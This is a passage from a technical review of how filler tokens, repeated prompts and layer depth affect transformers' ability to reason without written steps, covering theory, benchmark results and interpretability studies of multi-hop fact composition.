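TC⁰ is only an upper limit, and a transformer without filler may fall well short of it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that polynomially many blank tokens are enough to reach it, at least for transformers with a slightly idealized form of attention. Their construction uses each blank token to check one case. To test whether any three items in a list of $n$ have a certain property, the model can use $n^3$ blank tokens, one for every choice of three positions. It checks all the cases in parallel, and later layers combine the results.

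Merrill and Sabharwal also studied models that repeat a block of layers. A padded model that repeats the block about $\log n$ times can solve every problem in the next class up, where circuit depth may grow as $\log n$. *Looped Transformers*, a paper from November 2026, draws the same distinction, describing padding as workspace and repetition as sequential depth. Under the usual conjectures, a chain of thought is more powerful than either, but the model has to produce it one token at a time.

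London and Kanade (2025) proved in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that models with a fixed number of digits can compute only part of AC⁰ without filler tokens, but all of it with polynomially many. A circuit of some fixed polynomial size can simulate any of these models when it has no filler, and some tasks in AC⁰ need larger circuits. The proof allows a different model for each input length. If the number of digits grows logarithmically with input length, models with filler can compute all of TC⁰, but nobody has proved that they need the filler to do so.

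London and Kanade's construction uses one filler token for each gate and each wire of a circuit. It needs two transformer layers for every circuit layer, unlike the construction by Li and colleagues, in which the model writes out each gate's value. London and Kanade also proved that filler cannot fully substitute for layers. For any number of layers, there is some task that a transformer with that many layers cannot do with any polynomial amount of filler, but that a deeper transformer with filler can.

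London and Kanade then trained two-layer transformers to find the parity of strings of 20 to 300 bits. An ordinary model did no better than chance by 100 bits. A model whose positions could attend in both directions was nearly perfect up to 200 bits, and a model with one filler token per bit did better still. But no model beat chance at any length when trained only on final answers. They had to label each filler token with a partial result, such as whether the string contained at least one 1, at least two, and so on. The ordinary model trained on running parities instead, because only its last position can attend to the whole string. Filler tokens therefore made a direct method learnable, but only when the training labels specified what to compute at each position.

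### Three numbers that cancel

The best-known demonstration of filler tokens uses 3SUM, a task that Pfau and colleagues adapted for small transformers. The model receives a list of multi-digit items and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For the four items A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27, six filler dots are enough to solve the task, one for each pair of items.

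| Dot | Pair | Sum | Third item needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + B | 11 | 99 | No |
| 2 | A + C | 74 | 36 | No |
| 3 | A + D | 28 | 82 | No |
| 4 | B + C | 83 | 27 | Yes, D |
| 5 | B + D | 37 | 73 | Yes, C |
| 6 | C + D | 90 | 10 | Yes, B |

In one layer, each dot can attend to its two items and add them. In the next, it can search the list for the third item. The answer position then checks whether any dot found a match. No dot needs the result of another, so a longer list needs more dots but no more layers.

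Pfau and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with 34 million parameters from scratch. The models learned the task with or without filler when the lists had six items. With twelve items, models with filler scored 100%, while models without it scored 66%, close to guessing, despite making five times as many passes through the training data. A list of twelve items has 66 pairs and 220 triples, and a model without filler has only about a dozen positions in which to process them.

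In their second task, 2SUM-Transform, filler helped partly because it came after the whole question, which is a separate benefit from having more positions. The model had to count the pairs that add up to zero, but a shift had changed every digit, and only the last token of the question identified the shift. The model can attend only to earlier tokens, so it could not undo the shift while reading the items. The filler repeated the question after the shift was known. The best model with filler reached 94% accuracy, compared with 79% without filler and 95% with a written chain. A model could score about 75% just by learning which answers were common.

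The models learned to use filler only with certain kinds of training data. In the successful 3SUM runs, half of the training examples contained written chains listing the sums of all the pairs, and the other half had dots in place of those chains. When Pfau and colleagues trained on filler examples alone, accuracy on lists of fourteen items stayed at about 71%, the same as without filler.

Other models were trained on written chains whose steps depended on earlier ones. In these chains, the next digit was checked only for triples that cancelled in the first. The models failed to use filler dots in eight of nine runs. In the ninth, the model scored over 95%, but it still scored 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it was hardly using them. Models trained on dependent steps apparently do not learn to do the task in parallel.

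The 3SUM result shows that extra positions can replace written steps on a parallelizable task, as the interference-avoidance account predicts. But the need for such specific training fits the learnability account, as Kim and Suzuki's results on parity did. In most reasoning that people write down, later steps depend on earlier ones, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

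### From no benefit to some benefit

Early tests on large models supported that view. Pfau and colleagues cite two studies from 2023, by Lanham and colleagues and by Sachan, in which models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when answering directly. GPT-4 was a possible exception, gaining about ten points on GSM8K's school word problems in one early test but showing no clear gain on three other kinds of mathematical problem. London and Kanade report that Goyal and colleagues had more success when they included blank tokens in a model's pretraining, which improved its scores on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA.

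By the end of 2025, several models could use filler without any special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) tested models on 907 fairly easy competition problems and on generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. The models had to answer immediately. The filler was a count from 1 to 300 for the competition problems and 1 to 100 for the arithmetic. In another condition, the prompt repeated the problem five or ten times instead.

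| Model | Competition: direct (%) | Filler (%) | Repeats (%) | Arithmetic: direct (%) | Filler (%) | Repeats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 | 44.0 | 52.2 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
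| Qwen3-235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 | 16.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9 | 20.4 | 20.3 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 18.4 | 19.1 | 15.0 | 14.2 | 14.3 |

The models with the best direct scores gained most from filler, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 gained nothing. Pfau and colleagues had expected ordinary addition to be too simple for filler to help a large model, but Claude Opus 4.5 gained most on arithmetic. Greenblatt cautions that filler might help only with arithmetic, since the competition problems also involve a lot of arithmetic.

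The content of the filler made little difference. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 50% on the competition problems when the filler was dots and 51% when it was lorem ipsum. Very long filler was sometimes worse than shorter filler. On arithmetic, the same model's accuracy fell from 58.7% to 55.5% when the count went to 1,000 instead of 100.

Sin and colleagues found that changing the prompt can by itself improve direct answers. To check whether this explained the gain from filler, Greenblatt told Claude Opus 4.5 that filler would follow and then left it out. The model scored 45.8%, almost the same as with the ordinary prompt. It scored 50.4% when the filler was included without explanation, so the improvement came from the filler tokens rather than the announcement.

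In the table's strangest result, filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic accuracy by 21 points, while repeating the problem raised it by 15. If blank positions were all that mattered, both should have helped. The test procedure may partly explain the difference. Users cannot switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround and marked an answer wrong if the model returned any reasoning with it. In later tests, some amounts of filler and repetition made the model return reasoning much more often. The model could also have confused the filler, which consisted of numbers, with the numbers in the problem, although the same filler helped Gemini 2.5 Pro.

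Repeating a problem adds positions, as filler does, but it also lets the model process each part of the problem again using information from the whole. Positions in the first copy can't attend to anything that comes later, while every position in the second copy can attend to the complete first copy. This could be why GPT-5.2 gained eight points from repeats on arithmetic and almost nothing from filler.

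### How much of the gain from reasoning filler recovers

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. The share of that gain that filler recovered is

$$\frac{51.0 - 45.2}{90.6 - 45.2} = \frac{5.8}{45.4} \approx 0.13$$

or about an eighth. On simple factual questions, by contrast, repetitions of "Let me think." gave Gemini-2.5-Flash more than half of the gain it got from its own reasoning. The models and tests differ, but this is the pattern one would expect if written results matter more when a problem has several steps.

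The figure of an eighth could be too low or too high. Claude Opus 4.5 had extensive training in writing reasoning but, as far as anyone has reported, none in using filler, so filler might help more in a model trained to use it. The filler and the written reasoning also differed in length, though longer filler hardly improved results on these problems. The figure could be too high because the problems were easy enough for written reasoning to score near the maximum, especially if, as Greenblatt suspects, more than 2% of the answer keys are wrong. On harder problems, reasoning might have helped more, which would make filler's share smaller.

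The remaining seven eighths does not measure the value of serial depth either, because written steps help in other ways that filler does not, such as correcting small errors and bringing up useful facts.

Greenblatt also measured the benefit by problem difficulty, using Claude Opus 4.5's estimates of how long a strong school competitor would need for each problem. Repeats let the better models handle problems that take about 1.3 times as long, and the gain from filler levelled off at about the same point. In this test, the extra positions therefore let models handle only slightly harder problems.

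The effect was larger on questions that link facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, used questions such as on what day of the month the winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of iodine was born. To answer, a model has to recall that iodine's atomic number is 53, that Frits Zernike won the 1953 prize, and that he was born on the 16th. Counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions like this one. Claude Opus 4 improved from 17% to 31% on two-step questions but only from 5% to 7% on three-step ones.

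No model did much better than chance on four-step questions, even with filler. This may reflect a limit on how many steps in a row a model can do without writing them down, but the difficulty of each step also matters. Claude Opus 4.5 got more than 75% of four-step questions right without writing anything when the prompt contained tables of all the facts needed and repeated both the tables and the question. The tables made each step easier, because finding a fact in a table is easier than recalling it.

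### What models do at the dots

These results show that filler helps, but they don't show what the model uses it for. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined the activations of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four tasks. The table gives accuracy without and with filler, and the filler length varies between rows.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 (%) | Kimi K2 (%) |
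|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54 → 72 | Not reported |
| Two facts added together | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| A letter of a recalled name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| A system of equations | 2 × cad − 29, where cad = 2 × bec − 21 and bec = 50 | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

Kimi K2 was tested on slightly easier equations than DeepSeek V3. Filler before the question did not help, which makes sense if the model uses filler to work on the question, because it can't attend to later text while processing the filler. On the first task, counting in a scrambled order helped about ten points less than counting normally, so filler can also be distracting.

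Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, also benefited from filler. Its accuracy on the equations rose from 31% to 46% when Brauer and colleagues suppressed its reasoning and supplied filler. Accuracy also improved when the model wrote the filler itself. In the attempts where it followed the format, it scored 28.7% without filler, 39.2% after writing 25 dots and 45.8% after counting to 25. The analysis excluded attempts with the wrong number of dots, so the model could not have used the number of dots to encode information.

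Attention weights provide one piece of evidence about what happens inside the models. Without filler, the position that produces DeepSeek V3's answer directed at most 15.8% of its attention to the question, at layer 40. With filler, this fell to 3–4%, and the answer position directed 13% of its attention to the filler with 10 dots and 18% with 100. The dots in turn attended to the question and to earlier dots. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay from the question through the filler to the answer. However, attention weights don't prove that the model uses the information at the positions it attends to.

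To see what the dots contained, the researchers used the *logit lens*, which takes an activation vector from a middle layer and converts it into token probabilities the way the model normally converts the last layer's vector. They then looked at the most likely tokens. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers, the first number appeared mainly at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. Without filler, the two numbers appeared only weakly and without this separation.

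When the model got the sum wrong, both atomic numbers were usually still readable at the dots, but the sum was not. With ten dots, the sum was one of the two most likely numbers in 21.7% of DeepSeek V3's correct answers and 2.0% of its incorrect ones. Most failures on this task therefore seem to come from adding the numbers rather than recalling them.

The lens also worked for a reader who didn't know the correct values. Brauer and colleagues collected the 50 most distinctive tokens from the dots and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 what the model had been working on. When the models had answered correctly, Claude's first two guesses contained the intermediate values 82–94% of the time. When the researchers gave Claude the tokens from a different question, it almost never succeeded.

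The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that copied a model's stored vectors from one question to another. As a model reads a text, it stores vectors for each position, which later positions use when they attend to it. Brauer and colleagues copied the vectors stored at the dots in one question into a second question and changed nothing else. Both questions required adding the same number, but to different facts. Before the change, the first question's answer ranked 96th among the model's candidates for the second question. Afterwards it ranked 11th, and in 13% of cases the model gave it as its answer.

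For the sum of two atomic numbers, the lens showed the first number at 12 of the 53 filler positions. Transplanting only those 12 had 93% of the effect of transplanting all 53, while transplanting the other 41 had little effect. The model therefore keeps different intermediate results at different filler positions, and its answer depends on them. But complete swaps were rare, which suggests the answer position also draws on other parts of the text.

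### Why a dependent chain gained so much

Filler helped most on the task whose steps most clearly depend on one another. In the example, the model has to go from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and then 129, and it can't start the second half without the value of cad. The two atomic numbers can be looked up independently, yet filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on them by only three points. If filler provides only room for parallel computation, one might expect it to help more with the independent lookups.

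Some tasks with dependent steps are short enough for a model to complete within its layers, which resolves the puzzle. The equations need only four operations, and DeepSeek V3, which has about 60 layers, solved 31% of them without filler. Dots cannot make the chain of operations longer than the layers allow, but they may help the model complete a chain that fits.

The lens readings are consistent with this explanation. Brauer and colleagues compared 500 examples in each of three conditions. With no filler, the steps appeared at the answer position, with early values in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler seems to spread the model's usual single-pass calculation over more positions instead of turning it into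 a step-by-step one. The comparison is visual and covers one task, and the researchers do not claim that it proves the two methods differ.

This spreading could help in several ways. The equations include irrelevant variables, and a model answering directly has very few positions after the question in which to find the relevant ones and do the arithmetic. With dots, it can keep the value of cad at one position while using another to work out what to do with it. It could also repeat the same calculation at several dots and rely on the most common result, as a commenter on Redwood Research's blog suggested. Brauer and colleagues found each atomic number at a dozen or more dots, so the models do keep multiple copies, but nobody has shown that they use the copies to correct errors.

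DeepSeek V3 may have gained little on two facts because it usually recalls both numbers but fails to add them, so more room for recall doesn't help much. The small gain is also a net figure, since counting filler corrected about 9% of the answers and made a smaller number wrong. The result isn't general, because Kimi K2 gained eight points on the same task, and Greenblatt found that filler helped models substantially when they had to add several independent facts.

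The two tasks differ in too many ways for a reliable comparison of dependent and independent steps. One supplies its numbers in the prompt and the other requires recall, and the models started from different levels of accuracy. DeepSeek V3's gains from filler also varied by task. Its score nearly doubled on the equations but rose only about one point on Greenblatt's longer arithmetic expressions.

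### More computation or less interference

The gain on the equations is evidence against the strictest form of the step-communication account, in which a dependent task can benefit only from written results. It supports the idea that extra room helps, which could be because the model has more capacity to compute or because its computations interfere with one another less.

Filler cannot easily separate the effect of extra space from the effect of extra computation, because every dot adds both a new activation vector and another run of every layer's network on that vector. In 3SUM, the extra computation probably matters most, since the model has far more pairs to check than positions in the question. The atomic numbers look more like a case of interference, because they were hard to read with the lens when they shared the answer position and clear when they had separate dots. However, the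 lens may be worse than the model at reading a crowded vector. When the model answered incorrectly, the two numbers were well separated, but it still failed to add them.

A test could keep the number of filler dots and operations the same and vary how similar the stored items are. Two ages at death, for example, should be easier to confuse than an age and a chemical symbol. If the dots mainly reduce interference, they should help more with the similar items, but if they mainly add computation, similarity should matter much less. The test would first need pairs whose items the model recalls equally well when asked for each one separately.

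Experiments with filler also don't show what happens when steps cannot communicate, because the dots can still pass results to one another through attention. The model can compute 79 at one dot and turn it into 158 at another without writing either number. In DeepSeek V3, about a fifth of the later dots' attention at layer 40 went to earlier dots. Testing steps that cannot communicate would require an attention mask like the one in the experiment proposed earlier, and none of these studies used one.

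## Composing facts and functions

Composition means applying one function or lookup to the output of another. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model has to identify John Lennon before it can look up Yoko Ono. Models often can't answer such questions without written steps, even when they know both facts. This suggests that written steps do more than add serial depth, because the question needs only two lookups and modern models have dozens of layers.

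At least three things could go wrong:

- **Too little depth.** The model runs out of layers before it finishes the second lookup.
- **Too little capacity.** Attention cannot carry enough information to the position that needs it.
- **An unusable result.** The model works out that the performer is John Lennon, but only at a layer after which no layer can look up his spouse.

Writing "John Lennon" solves all three problems. The name enters at the bottom layer, so the model can use all its layers again, including those that are good at looking up facts about a named person. Attention also has less information to carry, because it is now clear which fact is needed. A gain from written steps therefore doesn't show which problem the model had. Experiments that change the model's internals or its training are more informative.

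### A two-hop question inside the model

Researchers call each lookup a *hop* and the linking result, here John Lennon, the *bridge entity*. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced two-hop questions through six open models with 32 to 80 layers. They first removed questions that a model could answer by association. For example, a model that completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" didn't need to identify the performer.

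The researchers used Patchscopes, a method that copies an activation vector into another prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector contains. At the word "Imagine", the description named the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly when the vector came from an early layer. Middle layers then passed information about the entity to the last position of the question, where the final answer appeared in later layers.

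Biran and colleagues suggested that models fail when they finish the first lookup too late. The table shows the average layer at which the bridge entity first became readable. For the two-hop questions the model got wrong, it had answered both single-hop questions correctly.

| Model | Layers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
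| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

Only three of the six models show a clear delay. Even in Llama 3 8B, where the delay is largest, 20 layers remain after the bridge entity appears, and a successful first lookup takes only about nine. Too little depth therefore probably doesn't explain most of these failures, unless the second lookup is much harder than the first.

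The researchers then tried *back-patching*. They took an activation vector from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position, and continued the forward pass from there. This recovered the right answer in 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. However, they counted a failure as recovered if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has almost 500 pairs. The percentages therefore measure how often a useful pair exists, not how often a fixed pair would work. Back-patching also gives the model more layers and lets its early layers work on the result, so the experiment can't show whether the original failures came from too little depth or from a result the model couldn't use.

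Other early studies found that recalling the bridge entity isn't enough. According to *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), Sohee Yang and colleagues found in 2024 that Llama 2 models recalled the bridge entity reliably but often failed to use it for the second hop. In 2025, Zeping Yu and colleagues traced some failures to upper layers where the signal for the bridge entity outweighed the signal for the answer. This is closer to interference than to a lack of depth, since both results were present. Yu and colleagues improved accuracy substantially by letting lower layers attend to higher-layer results at other positions.

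### Facts that a model learned separately

How a model learned the facts also matters. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so the models couldn't have memorized answers to the combined questions. The models failed to combine two invented facts learned separately. They could succeed when the two facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt, or when one of them was a real fact from earlier training. Too few layers can't explain this difference, because every question had two hops and each model's number of layers stayed the same.

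Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and on two-hop questions built from 95% of them. The other 5% appeared in training only as single facts. After long training, the model answered new two-hop questions perfectly if both facts had appeared in other two-hop questions. It also learned to handle questions where only the second fact had. But when the second fact had not appeared in one, accuracy stayed near chance.

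The model had formed the bridge entity correctly by layer 5, so the difficulty lay in the layers above. When the model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only convert it into an output. The upper layers can therefore learn to pass on the answer without learning to look it up. In a two-hop question, they receive "John Lennon" and have to look up his spouse, which they have never had to do for the held-back facts.

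Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation with two fixes. First, they trained only the upper layers on the held-back facts, supplying each fact as activation vectors instead of tokens. Accuracy rose substantially, although this training contained no two-hop questions. Second, they made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so that facts learned in the lower layers were also available in the upper ones. The model still ran eight layers, and its accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was new to two-hop questions and to 84% when both facts were.

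Neither repair added layers, so this is the clearest evidence that a model can compute an intermediate result but be unable to use it. Sharing weights also made the vector for the bridge entity at layer 5 similar to the vector for the same entity at layer 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.81. In the ordinary model the similarity was about zero, as if the two halves represented the same person differently. The models were small, but weight sharing also worked on sentences built from real facts, with 62% to 79% accuracy on the held-back second hops.

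A model that answers two-hop questions directly may have to store each fact twice if each layer can use only the facts stored within its reach. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, measured how many two-hop answers transformers of different sizes could learn. The results were consistent with transformers learning each fact twice when they answer directly and once when they write out the bridge entity. The evidence is indirect, because probes did not find the second copy. If this interpretation is right, written steps also save storage, a benefit that has little to do with the chain's length.

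### Two and three hops in 2026

Newer models do much better than those of 2024. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, from January 2026, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly without written steps, while Gemini 3 Pro with filler reached the 60% and 34% mentioned earlier.

Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, so it should get about 99% of three-hop questions right if the hops are independent. With written reasoning, it got 96.8% of the whole set right. Without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4 did better than Opus 4.5 but still got only 31% of two-hop questions and 7% of three-hop questions right. Scores also varied with the facts used. On better-known facts, Claude Opus 4's two-hop score rose to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell slightly, from 60% to 53%.

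One experiment compared independent lookups with lookups that depend on an earlier result. The models had to look up two numbers and add them, such as the atomic number of uranium and Euler's age at death. In a harder version, they had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum.

| Model | Sum of two facts (%) | Element with that number (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.7 | 7.3 |
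| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.0 | 36.0 |

The extra lookup is trivial by itself, so the models must have had trouble using the sum. The harder questions left out atomic numbers as starting facts, but this probably made little difference. Brauer and colleagues found that when DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers, the sum appeared only in the last layers. If the same is true of these models, few layers remain for looking up the element, and those layers may not be able to use the sum. Either problem would produce this pattern.

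The Gemini results are somewhat less certain. Greenblatt estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the model's scores.

In *ImplicitHop* (October 2026), Detkov, Karish and colleagues compared how models combine facts from the prompt with how they combine facts from memory. They tested large DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models, with reasoning off, on chains of one to six Wikidata facts, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. The memory condition included only chains in which the model knew every fact. The prompt condition replaced all the names with invented ones and mixed in 16 decoy chains.

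With the facts in the prompt, every model got 100% of two-hop questions and at least 94% of three-hop questions right. From memory, they got only 37% to 64% of two-hop questions right, and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. The models can therefore follow two or three hops with the layers they have, and they struggle with two-hop questions only when the facts are in memory.

A likely reason is that attention can reach a fact in the prompt from many layers, but the model may store a remembered fact in only a few. If the model works out the bridge entity above those layers, it can no longer use the stored fact. This fits the explanation from Zhang and colleagues, though Detkov and colleagues did not examine the models' internals. It may also help explain why written steps did not help on MuSiQue, a dataset that includes supporting passages.

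Even with all the facts in the prompt, Kimi's accuracy fell from 99% on three hops to 81% on four, 58% on five and 29% on six. The drop could reflect a real limit on how many hops the model can chain together, but each extra hop also gives it another chance to pick up a decoy.

A second test suggests that the size of the intermediate result also matters. Detkov and colleagues gave the models a random network of 50 to 60 nodes, listed as pairs, and asked for a node exactly two links from a starting node. The models could name a direct neighbour 99% to 100% of the time, but a node two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. Both links were in the prompt, as in the Wikidata chains that the models solved perfectly. But each node had three neighbours on average, so the intermediate result was a set of names, and the model also had to exclude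 the starting node's direct neighbours. Limited capacity could explain the difference, although nobody has tested this directly.

Smaller models can fail to combine facts even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models that were trained from scratch and then asked for a person's birth year when the prompt included only the fact that the person was born in the same year as someone else. Most of the models were close to guessing. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, began to do better, and they lost most of their advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of other text. Models of this size should easily have the capacity for two lookups, so they had probably not yet learned to combine them.

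According to Pan and colleagues, the training data a model needs to learn to answer directly grows exponentially with the number of hops, though starting with shorter chains reduces it considerably. Ordinary text also contains too few facts that follow from combining others, and adding artificial examples helps. These findings support the learnability account, because a model with enough layers may still never have learned to use them to combine facts.

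A model that answers a multi-hop question correctly may not have done the lookups in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used Patchscopes on questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable before the answer, as in the 2024 study. On four-hop questions, Llama 3's final answer was readable at the last position from layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity was readable at the subject only from layer 5.6. The researchers suggest that early layers recall many loosely related facts and later layers select among them. Some of these questions may have been answerable by association, which would also make the answer appear early.

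### What one layer can carry

Theorists study composition using facts given in the prompt. Suppose a prompt lists every person's mother, then every person's profession, and then asks for the profession of John's mother. If the first table is $g$, the second is $f$ and John is $x$, the answer is $f(g(x))$. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single transformer layer cannot reliably compute this answer once the tables are large enough.

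Their proof uses three imaginary people. Faye knows the table of professions, Grace knows the table of mothers, and Xavier knows the question is about John. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier one message but cannot talk to each other. Grace tells him that John's mother is Helen. But Faye doesn't know the question is about Helen, so her message has to work for any mother. If both tables have $n$ entries and there are $n$ possible professions, she needs $n \log_2 n$ bits, enough to describe her whole table.

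A layer of attention works under the same restriction. At the position that produces the answer, each attention head computes a weighted average, which splits into contributions from the three parts of the prompt:

$$y = \frac{F + G + X}{F' + G' + X'}$$

Everything that this head learns from the table of professions is in $F$, a list of $d$ numbers, and $F'$, a single number. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, Faye's message therefore has only $H(d+1)p$ bits, and the layer must sometimes fail if

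$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n$$

With eight people and eight professions, the table of professions contains $8 \times 3 = 24$ bits, since picking one profession out of eight takes 3 bits. A layer with one head, two numbers per head and 4 bits per number can carry $1 \times (2 + 1) \times 4 = 12$ bits. There are $8^8$, or about 16.8 million, possible tables but only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ messages, so many tables produce the same message and Xavier cannot tell them apart. Faye could use her 12 bits to send four of the eight professions exactly, but Xavier would have to guess whenever Helen was among the other four. The theorem guarantees an error rate of at least one in six, whatever code Faye uses.

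A real layer with 32 heads of size 128 and 16-bit numbers can carry far more, up to 66,048 bits, so it is certain to fail only on tables with more than about 5,300 entries.

Peng and colleagues point out that the table of mothers hardly matters in the proof, because the proof doesn't limit Grace's message. The layer can't look up a profession before the person's name is available at the position doing the lookup. With two layers, the first can fetch "Helen" and the second can attend to Helen's entry alone, retrieving 3 bits instead of 24. Writing "Helen" as a token has the same effect.

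The theorem is therefore about capacity as much as depth. A single layer fails because it would have to carry a whole table, and could succeed if it were wide enough. A second layer helps because it lets the model look up one entry. The result supports the idea that later steps need earlier results, but not that two-hop questions exceed the depth of real models. It also doesn't explain most of the failures in 2026, which occur in models with dozens of layers and mainly on facts that are not in the prompt.

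### Several layers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the communication argument to any fixed number of layers. In their task, the prompt lists the functions as tables in reverse order, so the table needed last comes first. Language models attend only backwards, so the positions that hold this table have no information about which entry will be needed. Each layer then works like one round of messages, and a narrow model can apply only one more function per round.

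They proved that a model with $L$ layers needs a width that grows as some power of the prompt length to apply $L$ functions in sequence. With $L+1$ layers, it is enough for the number of parameters to grow as a power of the logarithm of that length. A single layer is also enough if the model writes out $L$ steps. Making up for one missing layer can therefore take far more width, at least for very long prompts. Kurtulush's calculation for Qwen-2.5-7B showed that these prompts would be far longer than any used in practice. Even for a model with two layers and a single head with 64 numbers of 16 bits, the theorem guarantees failure only beyond about $10^{770}$ tokens.

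Part of the difficulty comes from the order of the text. A transformer that can attend in both directions needs only about $\log L$ layers for the same task, because it can merge the tables in pairs, as it did with the shuffles. The task is also somewhat harder than a plain chain of lookups, because each function takes a second input from the question. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) notes that nobody had proved such a bound for ordinary multi-hop questions without restricting the attention patterns. According to *Indexing* (2026), lower bounds for models with several layers and unlimited precision were still an open problem in July 2026. The same paper reports that if each head attends to a single position, a one-layer transformer of any size needs exactly $k$ written steps to compose $k$ functions.

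### Feeding results back without writing them

If a model has computed a result that its remaining layers can't use, sending the result back to earlier layers should help even if the result never appears in the model's output. *Write Back the Δ* describes a way to do this without changing the model's weights. A small trained network selects which later layers send results back and which earlier layers receive them. This raised average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks by 2.1 to 2.3 points and accuracy on multi-hop tasks by 4.7 points. Sending back only what the layers in between had added worked better than sending the whole activation vector. Because the weights didn't change, the models must already have had both the result and the layers that could use it. But the feedback also lengthens the path a computation can take, so some of the gain may come from extra depth.

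Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026), in *The Temporal Residual*, published in November, went further by training the model to use the feedback. They gave Qwen3.5-4B-Base a second activation vector at each position, alongside the usual one. Every layer can read from it and add to it. If $B_\ell(t)$ is this second vector after layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and the model has $L$ layers, then

$$B_0(t) = \phi\big(B_L(t-1)\big)$$

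where $\phi$ rescales the vector. The state at the end of one position thus becomes the starting state at the next, as happens with a written token, but without compression into a single word.

They then trained this model and an ordinary one on reasoning in which filler tokens replaced part of the text. With no visible reasoning, the modified model solved 21% of GSM8K's school word problems when it answered immediately and 40% when it answered after a thousand filler tokens. The filler didn't help the ordinary model, and it didn't help the modified model when the researchers set the carried vector to zero. Both models had the same extra positions, so the gain must have come from passing results back to the early layers, as the step-communication account predicts. The modified model's 40% was still far below the more than 90% that these models score when they write out their reasoning.

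In a smaller experiment, Cai and colleagues tested the second vector and the feedback separately, measuring how well each version predicted reasoning text. Adding a second vector that did not carry over to the next position brought no improvement. Feeding results back into the usual vector brought about a fifth of the full gain, and the rest came only when the results had their own vector. They attribute this to interference, because the first layer normally receives a token in the usual vector and anything added there competes with it.

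## How far the steps in a chain depend on one another

The number of dependent steps a task requires doesn't show how a model uses the text it writes. In a chain of several thousand tokens, each line may build on the one before, or the model may produce many separate results and combine them only at the end. One way to find out is to compare a single chain of 8,000 tokens with eight chains of 1,000, each written without access to the others. If later steps need earlier ones, the eight short chains should do worse.

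### Finding a route through a network

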